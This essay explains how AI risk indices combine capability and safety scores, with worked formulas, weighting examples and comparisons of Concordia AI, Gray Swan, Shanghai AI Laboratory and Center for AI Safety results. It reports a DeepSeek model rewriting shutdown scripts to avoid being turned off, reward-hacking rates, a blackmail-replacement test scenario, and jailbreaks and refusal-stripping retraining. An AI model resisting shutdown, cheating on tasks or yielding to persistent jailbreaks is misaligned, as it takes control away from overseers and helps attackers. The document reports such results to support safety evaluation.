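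The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time with ten attempts, which fits this pattern. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success. Persistence could work even against models with the best recent results. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attack seeking chemical-weapons help has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%.

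Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. A model might refuse 95% of requests by always refusing on 19 topics and never on the twentieth. Repeating a request on one of the 19 would then never work, while a single request on the twentieth always would. A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt may have a better chance than the first. The formula is useful for showing why an average can mislead, but not for forecasting how often attacks will succeed.

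Another approach is to measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. The experts eventually succeeded with both models, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them the same result.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A dollar figure is easier to relate to real attackers than a refusal rate is. A safeguard that costs $50 to defeat will stop people who are merely curious, while one that costs $50,000 will stop most individuals but not a government.

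FAR.AI also argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker can choose which model to use, so one capable model with poor safeguards can undo much of the benefit of good safeguards elsewhere. Statements like "40% of models scored above 80" can therefore mislead. Even if the share rose to 90%, attackers would use one of the remaining 10%, provided it was capable enough to help them.

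### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

In November 2026, Concordia AI published a much closer look at a single model, the August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee fixed in advance and had no power over the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. As partial evidence of its expertise, it notes that the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators. The office considered applicants' experience in testing models, though being selected isn't an accreditation. The findings are better evidence of independence, because several are unflattering to DeepSeek.

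The testers compared the model with its April predecessor as well as the three competitors already named. They used standard benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Most importantly, they tested the model with and without additional guardrails, which are safeguards, such as filters, that supplement its trained refusals.

The August release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro was substantially safer than its predecessor, which NVIDIA's documentation page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, describes as a preview that the new version replaces. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI had already examined the earlier version's built-in safeguards against requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. They called the safeguards brittle and the results stark.

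Much of the improvement disappeared, however, when Concordia AI's testers used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the model's replies instead of working through a fixed list. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk domain. Testing only with ordinary harmful requests, or even with known jailbreaks, would have greatly overstated how safely this model behaves with a determined attacker.

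Guardrails recovered a good part of the loss, improving the model's robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. Biology may be easier to guard because fewer ordinary users ask about dangerous pathogens than about computer code, so a filter can be strict without annoying many people. The smallest gain is less than half the smallest fall, so in at least one domain the guarded model remained much easier to misuse under attack than its ordinary score suggests.

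With guardrails on, the model performed at least as well on safety as comparable open-weight models. This comparison is fair only if the other models also had guardrails, because a filter can make almost any model look better than an unfiltered one.

On harmful manipulation, the August model was worse than its predecessor at manipulating people covertly because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models. Its lower skill and greater reluctance both reduce the risk, but the lower skill may not last, since a later model could easily become more skillful.

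### The shutdown tests

To assess loss of control, the testers examined the model's honesty and also what it did when someone was about to turn it off. One benchmark they used, Shutdown-Resistance, seems to follow experiments that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025. In those experiments, an agent worked through a series of simple problems on a computer. Partway through, it learned that the computer would shut down before the agent could finish, and it could edit the script that would carry out the shutdown. The experimenters recorded whether it let the shutdown go ahead.

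DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. That is a large improvement, but 12% isn't low for an agent that someone might leave running for weeks. If an agent had a 12% chance of interfering in each of ten such situations, it would have about a 72% chance of interfering at least once (1 − 0.88^10).

Developers train agents very hard to finish tasks, and a shutdown gets in the way of finishing, which is a simpler explanation for these results than an urge to survive. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions about shutdown might solve most of the problem if the agent is too focused on its task, but a model that really valued its own survival might ignore them. The cause makes little difference to an operator who needs to stop an agent immediately.

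Another test, Anthropic's Agentic-Misalignment, places a model in a fictional company, where the model might discover that someone plans to replace it and that it could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. The testers found that DeepSeek's model often recognized both this test and Shutdown-Resistance as tests, so Concordia AI urges caution in interpreting the results.

Both tests still measure something closer to loss of control than MASK does, because they record actions and not just statements. They also show why a safety score for this domain shouldn't rest on honesty alone, since an agent could disable its off switch and then truthfully report it.

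### Guarded services and downloaded weights

DeepSeek V4 Pro can reach users in several ways. DeepSeek can offer it as a service with guardrails, and other companies can host it with their own guardrails or none. NVIDIA, for instance, offers the August release through a trial service. Anyone can also download the weights under the MIT license, which lets people modify and redistribute them.

These differences matter more for safety than for capability. The model's knowledge of biology is much the same wherever it runs, but the filters run only on the service's computers. A model might score 85 for safety on ordinary harmful requests, 30 under adaptive attack without guardrails, and 70 under the same attack with them. All three scores could be accurate. The 70 would best describe the risk from attackers who use the guarded service, while the 30 would be closer for those who run the model themselves.

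Even the lower number may overstate how safe the model is once someone has downloaded its weights. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only through a programming interface, so the unguarded results cover attacks that use clever prompts but not attacks that retrain the model. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of retraining can remove most of a model's refusals.

A company that runs its model as a service can also respond to attacks. It can suspend an account that has sent 50 suspicious requests, which makes the repeated attempts in the table above much harder. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the company can update its filters for every user within hours. A person running a downloaded model at home can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing, and releasing a better version later doesn't change the copies already downloaded. By the time Concordia AI published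 its assessment, the August weights had been public for about three months.

In the 2025 Q3 edition, open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. But unless an index's formula adjusts for open weights, an open-weight model and a closed model with equal scores can pose quite different risks, because only the closed model's owner can keep its safeguards in place.

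A difference in safeguards can also outweigh a gap in capability. DeepSeek's model trailed the frontier in dangerous capabilities, but Concordia AI cautions that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use. A would-be attacker may get more help from a moderately capable model that answers every question than from a more capable one that keeps refusing.

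## How the two scores are weighted and combined

How an index combines its capability and safety scores determines whether it rates a weaker model that answers every question as riskier than a stronger one that keeps refusing. Suppose model A scores 85 for capability and 80 for safety, while model B scores 40 and 50. A has more dangerous skills, but B is easier to misuse, so either could rank as riskier depending on which sensible formula the index uses.

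Concordia AI's launch announcement reports risk indices, capability scores and safety scores, but not the formula that connects them, the weight of each benchmark or the reasons for the weights. It also doesn't mention an adjustment for open-weight models. The headline of Concordia AI's August 2026 update refers to a "key threshold" that several models had crossed, but doesn't state where the threshold lies or how version 2.0 changed the method. The formulas below illustrate how an index of this kind can work and may differ from Concordia AI's own.

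Whatever the formula, the publisher has to put the benchmark results on a common scale and decide how much each one counts. It can then add them up into a capability score and a safety score, and combine the two.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100, but a simple average of those scores can mislead because the same score can mean very different things on different benchmarks. Random guessing scores about 25 on WMDP's four-option questions and 0 on CyBench's hacking tasks. A score of 45 is above the human expert score on BioLP-Bench (about 38) but far below the one on SeqQA (79).

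One remedy is to rescale each benchmark between two fixed points:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − low) / (high − low)

The low point might be the score from guessing, 25, and the high point a perfect score, 100. Rescaling between these points changes the top WMDP-Cyber score in the 2025 Q3 edition from 88.0 to 84.0, and the top score a year earlier from 68.9 to 58.5. This raises the year's improvement from 28% to 44% without any change in the models' answers.

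A publisher could also use the worst and best models in the current edition as the two points. This spreads the models out well, but whenever a new model sets a record, the scale moves and every other model's score drops. That's tolerable in a ranking for a single date, but it makes the trend across editions impossible to read.

Scores near the top of the scale also leave little room to record improvement. The best score on CyberSecEval 2's exploitation test was already 91.7 in the first edition, so that test could add at most 8.3 more points however much models improved. The publisher eventually has to introduce a harder test, and scores fall when it does. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, handles this by re-scoring all its earlier models whenever it revises its Intelligence Index, according to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. Re-scoring keeps the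 whole trend on one scale, but it requires money and continued access to the old models, which developers often withdraw.

### Choosing the weights

The three cyber tests in Concordia AI's launch findings show how much weights can matter. One can compare a hypothetical model that matched the best score on each test in 2025 Q3 with another that matched the best scores from a year earlier.

| Weights | A year earlier | 2025 Q3 | Rise |
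|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49.8 | 73.2 | 47% |
| CyBench one half, the others one quarter each | 43.6 | 64.9 | 49% |
| WMDP-Cyber only | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| CyberSecEval 2 exploitation only | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| CyBench only | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |

Moving some weight to CyBench barely changes the rise in the score but lowers its current value by 8 points, which would matter a lot if there were a threshold at 70. Across all possible weightings, the same abilities can score anywhere from 40 to 92.

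The imaginary model reflects a real possibility, because an attacker can use one model to find a weakness and another to write code that exploits it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contains a similar calculation for companies' written safety policies. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of the twelve developers the paper covers. The good practices are scattered across companies, which a table of company totals would not show.

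The effect of equal weights depends on how the publisher counts tests. If SeqQA and CloningScenarios, both from LAB-Bench, each count as a test alongside BioLP-Bench, LAB-Bench has two thirds of the weight in the biology score. If their scores are averaged and LAB-Bench counts as one test, it has half. A model with 45 on BioLP-Bench, 70 on SeqQA and 60 on CloningScenarios gets 58.3 by the first method and 55 by the second.

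Experts can instead give more weight to the tests that best reflect a real attack. CyBench, for example, should probably count more than WMDP-Cyber, but there's no obvious reason to count it twice as much rather than three times. In a weighted average, giving CyBench twice the weight of WMDP-Cyber also means that a two-point gain on WMDP-Cyber offsets a one-point loss on CyBench. An expert who calls hacking tasks "twice as important" may not intend that trade-off.

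Artificial Analysis has published weights of this kind for general ability. After its September 2026 revision, the Intelligence Index gave 30% to agentic work, 30% to general knowledge and reasoning over long texts, 20% to coding and 20% to science. Anyone who disagrees with these weights can recalculate the index. Writing about indices that compare countries, Saisana and Tarantola (2002) argued that the choice of components and weights should be transparent, and warned that it could become a target of political challenge. AI developers have at least as much reason as governments to challenge a ranking in which they do badly.

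A test's assigned weight can also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. Models barely differed on WMDP-Chem in 2025. If that test had made up most of the chemistry capability score, every model would have had nearly the same score, and the chemistry index would mainly have ranked models by how often they refuse. A reader could easily mistake this for a ranking of chemical skill.

The weights don't affect the result in the clearest of the relative assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A model that scores lower than an older one on every benchmark gets a lower capability score under any set of positive weights. The weights matter when each model scores higher on some benchmarks, as leading models usually do.

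### Average or worst case

Averaging may be the wrong way to combine safety scores. Suppose a model scores 90 for refusing the harmful biology questions in SciKnowEval, 15 on the more technical requests in SOSBench and 80 for resisting jailbreaks. Its average is about 62, but an attacker who phrases requests in technical language will get past the model most of the time, so 15 is a better measure of its safety against that attacker.

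A publisher could use the lowest safety score instead of the average. If the same model scored 70 for biology capability, and the publisher multiplied that score by the missing share of safety, the index would be about 27 with the average and 59.5 with the lowest score. The higher number better describes the danger from someone who looks for the weakest point.

If the index uses a model's lowest score, one badly designed or unusually difficult test can determine the whole result, however well the model does on the others. Adding tests can only lower that score or leave it unchanged, so models would seem to become less safe as the testing improved. As a compromise, the publisher could average the two or three weakest results, or give most of the weight to adaptive jailbreaks, which sharply lowered the DeepSeek model's safety scores.

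### Multiplying or averaging the two scores

Let C be the capability score and S the safety score, both from 0 to 100. One possible risk index multiplies capability by the share of safety that is missing:

R = C × (1 − S/100)

For model A this gives 85 × 0.20 = 17, and for model B it gives 40 × 0.50 = 20. Another possible index takes the mean of capability and missing safety:

R = (C + 100 − S) / 2

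Now A gets 52.5 and B gets 45, so the order reverses.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 17 | 52.5 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| A without safeguards | 85 | 0 | 85 | 92.5 |
| A with a perfect safety score | 85 | 100 | 0 | 42.5 |
| No dangerous skills, no refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The last row is the best argument for multiplying the two scores. A model with no dangerous skills can't help an attacker even if it never refuses, but averaging ranks it above B. Misuse requires both a capable model and a way past its safeguards, and multiplying the scores gives zero when either is missing.

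Multiplying causes the opposite problem when A passes every safety test. Its index falls to zero, even though someone may find a jailbreak next week that the tests didn't include. A publisher could cap the safety score, for instance at 95, so that A's index would be at least 4.25, but the cap would be another judgment that readers could dispute.

The two formulas also give developers different incentives. Under the mean, one extra point of safety always lowers the index by half a point. Under the product, it lowers A's index by 0.85 and B's by 0.40, because A has more capability for its safeguards to hold back. An extra point of capability adds only 0.20 to A's index but 0.50 to B's. The product therefore gives the developers of the most capable models the strongest incentive to improve safeguards, which seems right. But it also means that adding capability raises their index only slightly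 as long as their safety scores stay high.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The reasoning is that a model with a strong motive and capabilities remains controllable if it can't evade monitoring. If one model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three factors and another scores 0.5 on each, the products are 0.081 and 0.125, so the second ranks as more dangerous. Averaging would give 0.63 and 0.50, reversing the order.

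The framework still takes plain averages within each factor, which the argument for multiplying doesn't justify. A model that is excellent at one way of evading monitors and hopeless at four others gets a low evasion score, even though one way may be all it needs. The framework partly addresses this by letting testers with a specific scenario in mind use only the score for the relevant ability.

Concordia AI's early results are more consistent with multiplying the capability and safety scores than with averaging them. In the first edition, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four domains, even though they included some of the most capable models in biology. If safety is subtracted from 100 and then averaged with capability, a model that scores 90 for both gets an index of 50, the same as a model that scores 50 for both. If the two numbers are instead multiplied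 and divided by 100, the first model gets 9 and the second 25. Other formulas could produce the same pattern, including a mean that gives safety extra weight.

### When users can remove the safeguards

If A is an open-weight model, a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing, which raises its product index from 17 to 85. Using the measured safety score therefore understates the risk from such users, but setting the score to zero would overstate the risk from everyone else.

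A middle course is to assume that some share of would-be attackers, k, leave the safeguards in place. The expected index is then:

R = k × C × (1 − S/100) + (1 − k) × C = C × (1 − k × S/100)

The publisher multiplies the safety score by k before calculating the index. If 70% of attackers leave A's safeguards in place, A's index is 85 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.80) = 37.4. That is above B's 20, so this adjustment alone would reverse the ranking if B were a closed model.

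Nobody has a good estimate of k. It probably differs between a teenager trying to break into a school network and a state weapons program, and it falls each time someone uploads a version of the model with its refusals already removed. Publishing both 17 and 85 avoids guessing it. Two scores would be harder to rank models by, but it would be clear what each one measures: 17 is how dangerous the model is as released, and 85 is how dangerous it is in the hands of someone who can alter it.

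### Why a doubled index need not mean doubled risk

If a model's capability score stays at 90 while its safety score falls from 98 to 96 between editions, its product index rises from 1.8 to 3.6. A journalist could accurately report that the model's risk index had doubled, even though its safety score fell by only two points.

Both descriptions are fair in a way. If safety is simply the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, the number of harmful answers has doubled, from 2 to 4 per 100 harmful requests. But a change this small may well be noise. With 500 test requests, a measured refusal rate of 98% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, so the index could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.9, a fourfold range. For model B, whose safety score is 50, the same number of requests gives a range of about 18 to 22. Percentage changes in the index are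 therefore least reliable for the safest models.

Percentages also depend on arbitrary choices in the formula. If a publisher took the square root of every product index, the models would stay in the same order, but each doubling would become a rise of 41%, and B's lead over A would shrink from 18% to 8%. Both versions rank the models the same way, so neither percentage can be the true difference in risk.

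Harm doesn't rise in proportion to capability scores. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and a model's capability score is its percentage chance of getting each step right. The whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time at a score of 40 (0.4⁵) and about 33% of the time at a score of 80 (0.8⁵), so doubling the score makes success 32 times as likely. If the hard part of another attack is getting hold of a chemical, the same improvement in the model might make almost no difference.

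The ratio between two scores can mislead even when each score has a clear meaning. In Gray Swan's tracker, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of working on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, about four times the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon and 50% for GPT-6.2 Astra, less than double. After several hundred attempts, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded with both.

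A change in points is safer to interpret than a percentage change, and it should always be reported with the starting level. A 50% rise could take an index from 2 to 3 or from 40 to 60. The severalfold rise that Concordia AI announced in August 2026 should also be read in points alongside its starting level, because a product of two scores can multiply quickly when it starts near zero.

Equal numbers in different domains don't mean equal risk. An index of 30 in cyber offense and an index of 30 in biology involve different tests, experts and kinds of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that AI risks range from economic losses to deaths and violations of rights, which may have no common measure. They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In a total across domains, a low chemistry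 score could offset an alarming one in biology. Concordia AI avoids this by giving each domain its own index.

### The risk Pareto frontier

A publisher can also keep the two scores separate. Concordia AI reports a risk Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score.

If A and B are the only models, both are on the frontier, because A is more capable and B is less safe. Model D has a capability of 60 and a safety score of 45. Adding it removes B from the frontier, because D is more capable and less safe than B. A stays because D is less capable than A. A fourth model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 85 would not be on the frontier, because A is more capable and less safe.

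The frontier is useful to readers who distrust the publisher's formula for the risk index, because it doesn't depend on that formula. Whether the publisher multiplies or averages the scores, or uses any other formula in which the index rises with capability and falls with safety, the model with the highest index is one of the few on the frontier. If it weren't, some other model would be more capable and less safe, and would therefore have a higher index.

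In the first edition, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were much more capable than the others but no safer. That finding doesn't depend on how Concordia AI combined the scores.

The frontier depends on how Concordia AI built each score, because different benchmark weights could put different models on it. It can also include models that nobody needs to worry about. A weak model with a capability score of 10 stays on the frontier if its safety score is the lowest of all. The frontier also provides no single number to track from one edition to the next, and it doesn't show whether A or D deserves attention first. An official who has time to investigate only one model still has to decide how much capability matters compared with safety.

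### Scaling benchmarks statistically

The weights within a capability score are harder to avoid, but a publisher can let a statistical model do part of the work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for general ability. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

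Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. If α is 2, the predicted score is 88% when capability is one unit above difficulty and 12% when it is one unit below. Software adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

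This approach works even when most models have no score on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale without having a benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. A recurring index could therefore replace a saturated benchmark without breaking the trend, provided enough models had scores on both the old benchmark and the new one.

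The resulting scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, and fixed the size of a unit by setting that benchmark's slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65, which makes GPT-5 look 66% more capable. But adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well, and GPT-5 would then look only 9% more capable, although the difference would still be 1.05 units. Similarly, 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot.

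To interpret the units, Ho and colleagues compared them with the task lengths in METR's time-horizon test and found that the two were closely related. By their equation, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (high) is a 27% increase in the capability score and roughly an eightfold increase in task length. Indices built on the two scales would therefore rank the models identically but report very different increases.

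Statistical scaling still involves judgment about weights. The team acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves has almost the same effect as doubling its weight. The choice of benchmarks also determines what "capability" means.

A bigger problem for a risk index is the assumption that one number can describe a model's abilities. That assumption held fairly well for general ability, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A risk index is partly meant to catch a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing, which a single general scale tends to hide. A separate scale for each domain would help, but it needs plenty of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded any model with results on three or fewer, while the launch findings for chemistry listed only one capability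 test.

Safety scores would probably suit this method even less. Capable models tend to do well on many tests, so one number can summarize their capabilities. But a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests and still lie under pressure, so refusal and honesty may need separate scales.

Ho and colleagues also tried to detect sudden accelerations in progress, which a recurring index might well be used to do. In simulations under realistic conditions, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A publisher that sees a jump in its index should look for other evidence before announcing that the danger is growing faster.

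### Testing how much the choices matter

Economists and statisticians faced most of these problems long ago, with indices that rank countries on competitiveness or quality of life. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends an uncertainty analysis, which varies the debatable choices and measures how much the results change, and then a sensitivity analysis, which identifies which choice causes most of that change.

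With only two models, the check can be done by hand. Let w be the weight on capability in a weighted average, and 1 − w the weight on missing safety. A's index is 85w + 20(1 − w), and B's is 40w + 50(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 0.4, so A ranks as riskier at any higher weight on capability and B at any lower one. If weights from 0.3 to 0.7 all seem defensible, A ranks as riskier over three quarters of that range. Multiplying capability by missing safety ranks B as riskier, so a full test has to vary the formula as well as the weights.

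For an index with dozens of models, a computer recalculates the ranking thousands of times. In each run it might draw new weights at random from a plausible range, leave out one benchmark, rescale the scores in a different way and switch between a product and a mean. The publisher then reports the range of ranks each model received. It can describe a model as one of the three riskiest if the model ranks there in every run, but a rank that varies between third and fifteenth isn't meaningful.

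The same exercise should include measurement error. If every capability and safety score could be wrong by 4 points either way, A's product index could be from about 13 to 21, and B's from about 17 to 24. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between 17 and 20 is poor evidence that B is riskier. Some errors affect many models at once. For example, a judge model that is too lenient could raise every safety score and leave the ranking almost unchanged.

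Concordia AI's launch findings give single figures, with no margins of error and no results under other weights. Gray Swan's tracker also shows a single percentage for each model and test on its front page. Ho and colleagues put error bars on each model's capability by measuring how far it could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, and they estimate that the capabilities of leading models rise by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. They also varied the minimum number of benchmarks per model and got very similar results. Their error bars don't cover the choice of benchmarks, which could easily matter more than the uncertainty they do cover.

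Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources. They also note that established risk management standards don't require a single value for a risk. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, is one of the paper's many authors, though he may not endorse all of it. Saisana and Tarantola advised using a composite together with its components. Concordia AI partly does this by publishing benchmark results alongside its indices, so readers can see whether a model's index rose because the model became better at hacking or because it refused less.

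## Other ways of scoring models

Concordia AI gives each model a number for each risk domain. Other publishers test models from many of the same companies, but they sort the models into zones, average the results across domains or report each result separately. One grades the companies instead of the models. The format matters because readers want different things. A business choosing between two models needs to see each model's scores, while an official watching for new dangers may care more about how capable the best model has become.

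### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published the first version of its risk analysis in July 2025. It covered seven areas: cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. The analysis followed a risk management framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, so the two organizations' views of what counts as dangerous aren't fully independent.

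The framework sets a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, beyond which the risk is intolerable. In the green zone, below both lines, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. To judge a risk, the laboratory considers where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible.

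In July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Every model was green for cyber offense and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were yellow for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted more detailed study of the threats before drawing firmer conclusions. A numerical index would have had to give those models a score, and many readers would have missed the doubt behind it.

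In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. They tested 13 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They did not test any DeepSeek models or any of the laboratory's own language models.

The update's abstract and introduction report findings by experiment and don't assign any model to a zone, so readers can't tell from them whether a model has moved from green to yellow. Models quickly solved CyBench's easy and medium hacking tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at finding their own errors and changing course. Newer reasoning models were significantly better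 at persuasion than the previous generation.

Some of the experiments examine what could happen to a model after its release. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if 1% to 5% of the examples used to retrain it were flawed. They also tested remedies, which few publishers of risk scores do. With one training method, persuasion shifted models' opinions up to 62% less. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits picked up from their own memories and tools.

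Zones have a practical advantage over scores because each color comes with advice about what to do, but they hide movement within a zone. If the yellow zone ran from 40 to 80 on some test, a model that improved from 41 to 79 would stay yellow, while one that went from 39 to 41 would change color, possibly through measurement error alone. A publisher can easily fix this by printing the score next to the color.

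### An average of six tests

The Center for AI Safety goes furthest toward a single number. The Risk Index on its AI Dashboard covers a whole model, and is the plain average of six test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

risk index = (sum of the six scores) / 6

Two of the tests are about misuse. One consists of virology questions that experts have marked as too hazardous to answer. The other, Agent Red Teaming, measures how well an agent resists attempts to make it break its rules, including prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads.

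The other four tests measure the model's own conduct. MASK is the honesty test that Concordia AI also uses. Machiavelli measures deception by models playing 30 text-based games, and TextQuests Harm measures how readily a model does needless harm in text adventures. The remaining test compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. Roughly speaking, a model that reports 90% confidence in its answers and gets 50% of them right is off by 40 points.

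The Future of Life Institute reproduces the dashboard's results as of 15 May 2026:

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Confidence error | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
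| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | None | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

These were the leading models of spring 2026, and several of their developers have since released stronger ones. Anthropic's position has been stable, though. When the Center for AI Safety launched the dashboard in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 33.6, about a point better than its successor's score in May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth at that time.

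The virology scores are the most worrying in the table. Since lower is safer, a score of 100 must mean that the model refused none of the hazardous questions. Five of the eight models refused almost none. Virology has a weight of only one-sixth, but it has a much larger influence on the ranking because its scores span 58 points. The Machiavelli scores span only 14, so that test hardly separates the models.

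The Risk Index is closer to an inverted version of Concordia AI's safety score than to Concordia's risk index, because it doesn't count dangerous skills. The dashboard reports capability on separate leaderboards. The Future of Life Institute considers this useful because the six tests correlate only weakly with general ability, so a developer can't easily pass off a more capable model as a safer one. But Mistral's score of 69.3 doesn't mean that its model could do more harm than Claude Opus 4.7. The index also has no test of cyber offense or chemistry.

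On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. A model that refuses every question about viruses, including a student's homework question, should lose points. That makes the index more useful to someone choosing a product. A biosecurity official might object that a model could make up for answering a few dangerous questions by answering many ordinary ones.

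### Separate results for each hazard

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker presents its results test by test. In early December 2026, it had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Gray Swan classes four of the areas as catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It classes the other five, which include security and bias, as general risks.

The front page gave these figures for the newest models:

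| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not shown | Not shown | 18.6% |

Each chemical or biological figure is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's reward hacking figure is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but its biological figure is only about twice as high, so no single ratio describes the difference between the two models.

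These percentages have a plain meaning, unlike an index of 47.1, but their average would not have one. If Gray Swan averaged a 6.2% chance of a successful jailbreak and an 8.0% rate of cheating, the result would be 7.1%, which is not the rate of any particular event.

The figures for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, and those for reward hacking cover 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, twice as many as Gemini 4 Neon. A tracker that reports each result separately can include models with gaps in their data, but someone comparing two models may find that only one has a result on the test they care about.

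Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. But outsiders then can't check the quality of the questions, as they can with a public benchmark such as CyBench, and have to trust Gray Swan.

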